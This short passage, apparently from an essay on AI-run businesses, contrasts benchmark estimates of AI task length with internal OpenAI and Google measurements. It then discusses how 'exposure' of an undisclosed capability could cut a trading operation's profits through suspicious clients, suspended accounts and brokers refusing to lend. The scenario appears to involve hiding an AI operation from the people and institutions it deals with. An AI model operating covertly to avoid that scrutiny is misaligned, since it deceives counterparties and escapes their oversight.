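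Building the business might take longer than the model's test scores suggest. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares data from inside OpenAI and Google with benchmark-based estimates of how long a task AI can complete. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times the length OpenAI had measured on its own work and 41 times Google's. A group that relied on benchmarks might expect its model to run a trading desk unattended for weeks, then find that someone had to correct it several times a day.

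Exposure can cut profits long before anyone identifies the capability. A client who suspects something odd may stop sending work, and a marketplace can suspend the account. The small trader depends most on its broker. If the broker refused to lend, a trading account with a Sharpe ratio of 2 and a volatility of 10% would make about $1 million in six months instead of $17 million.
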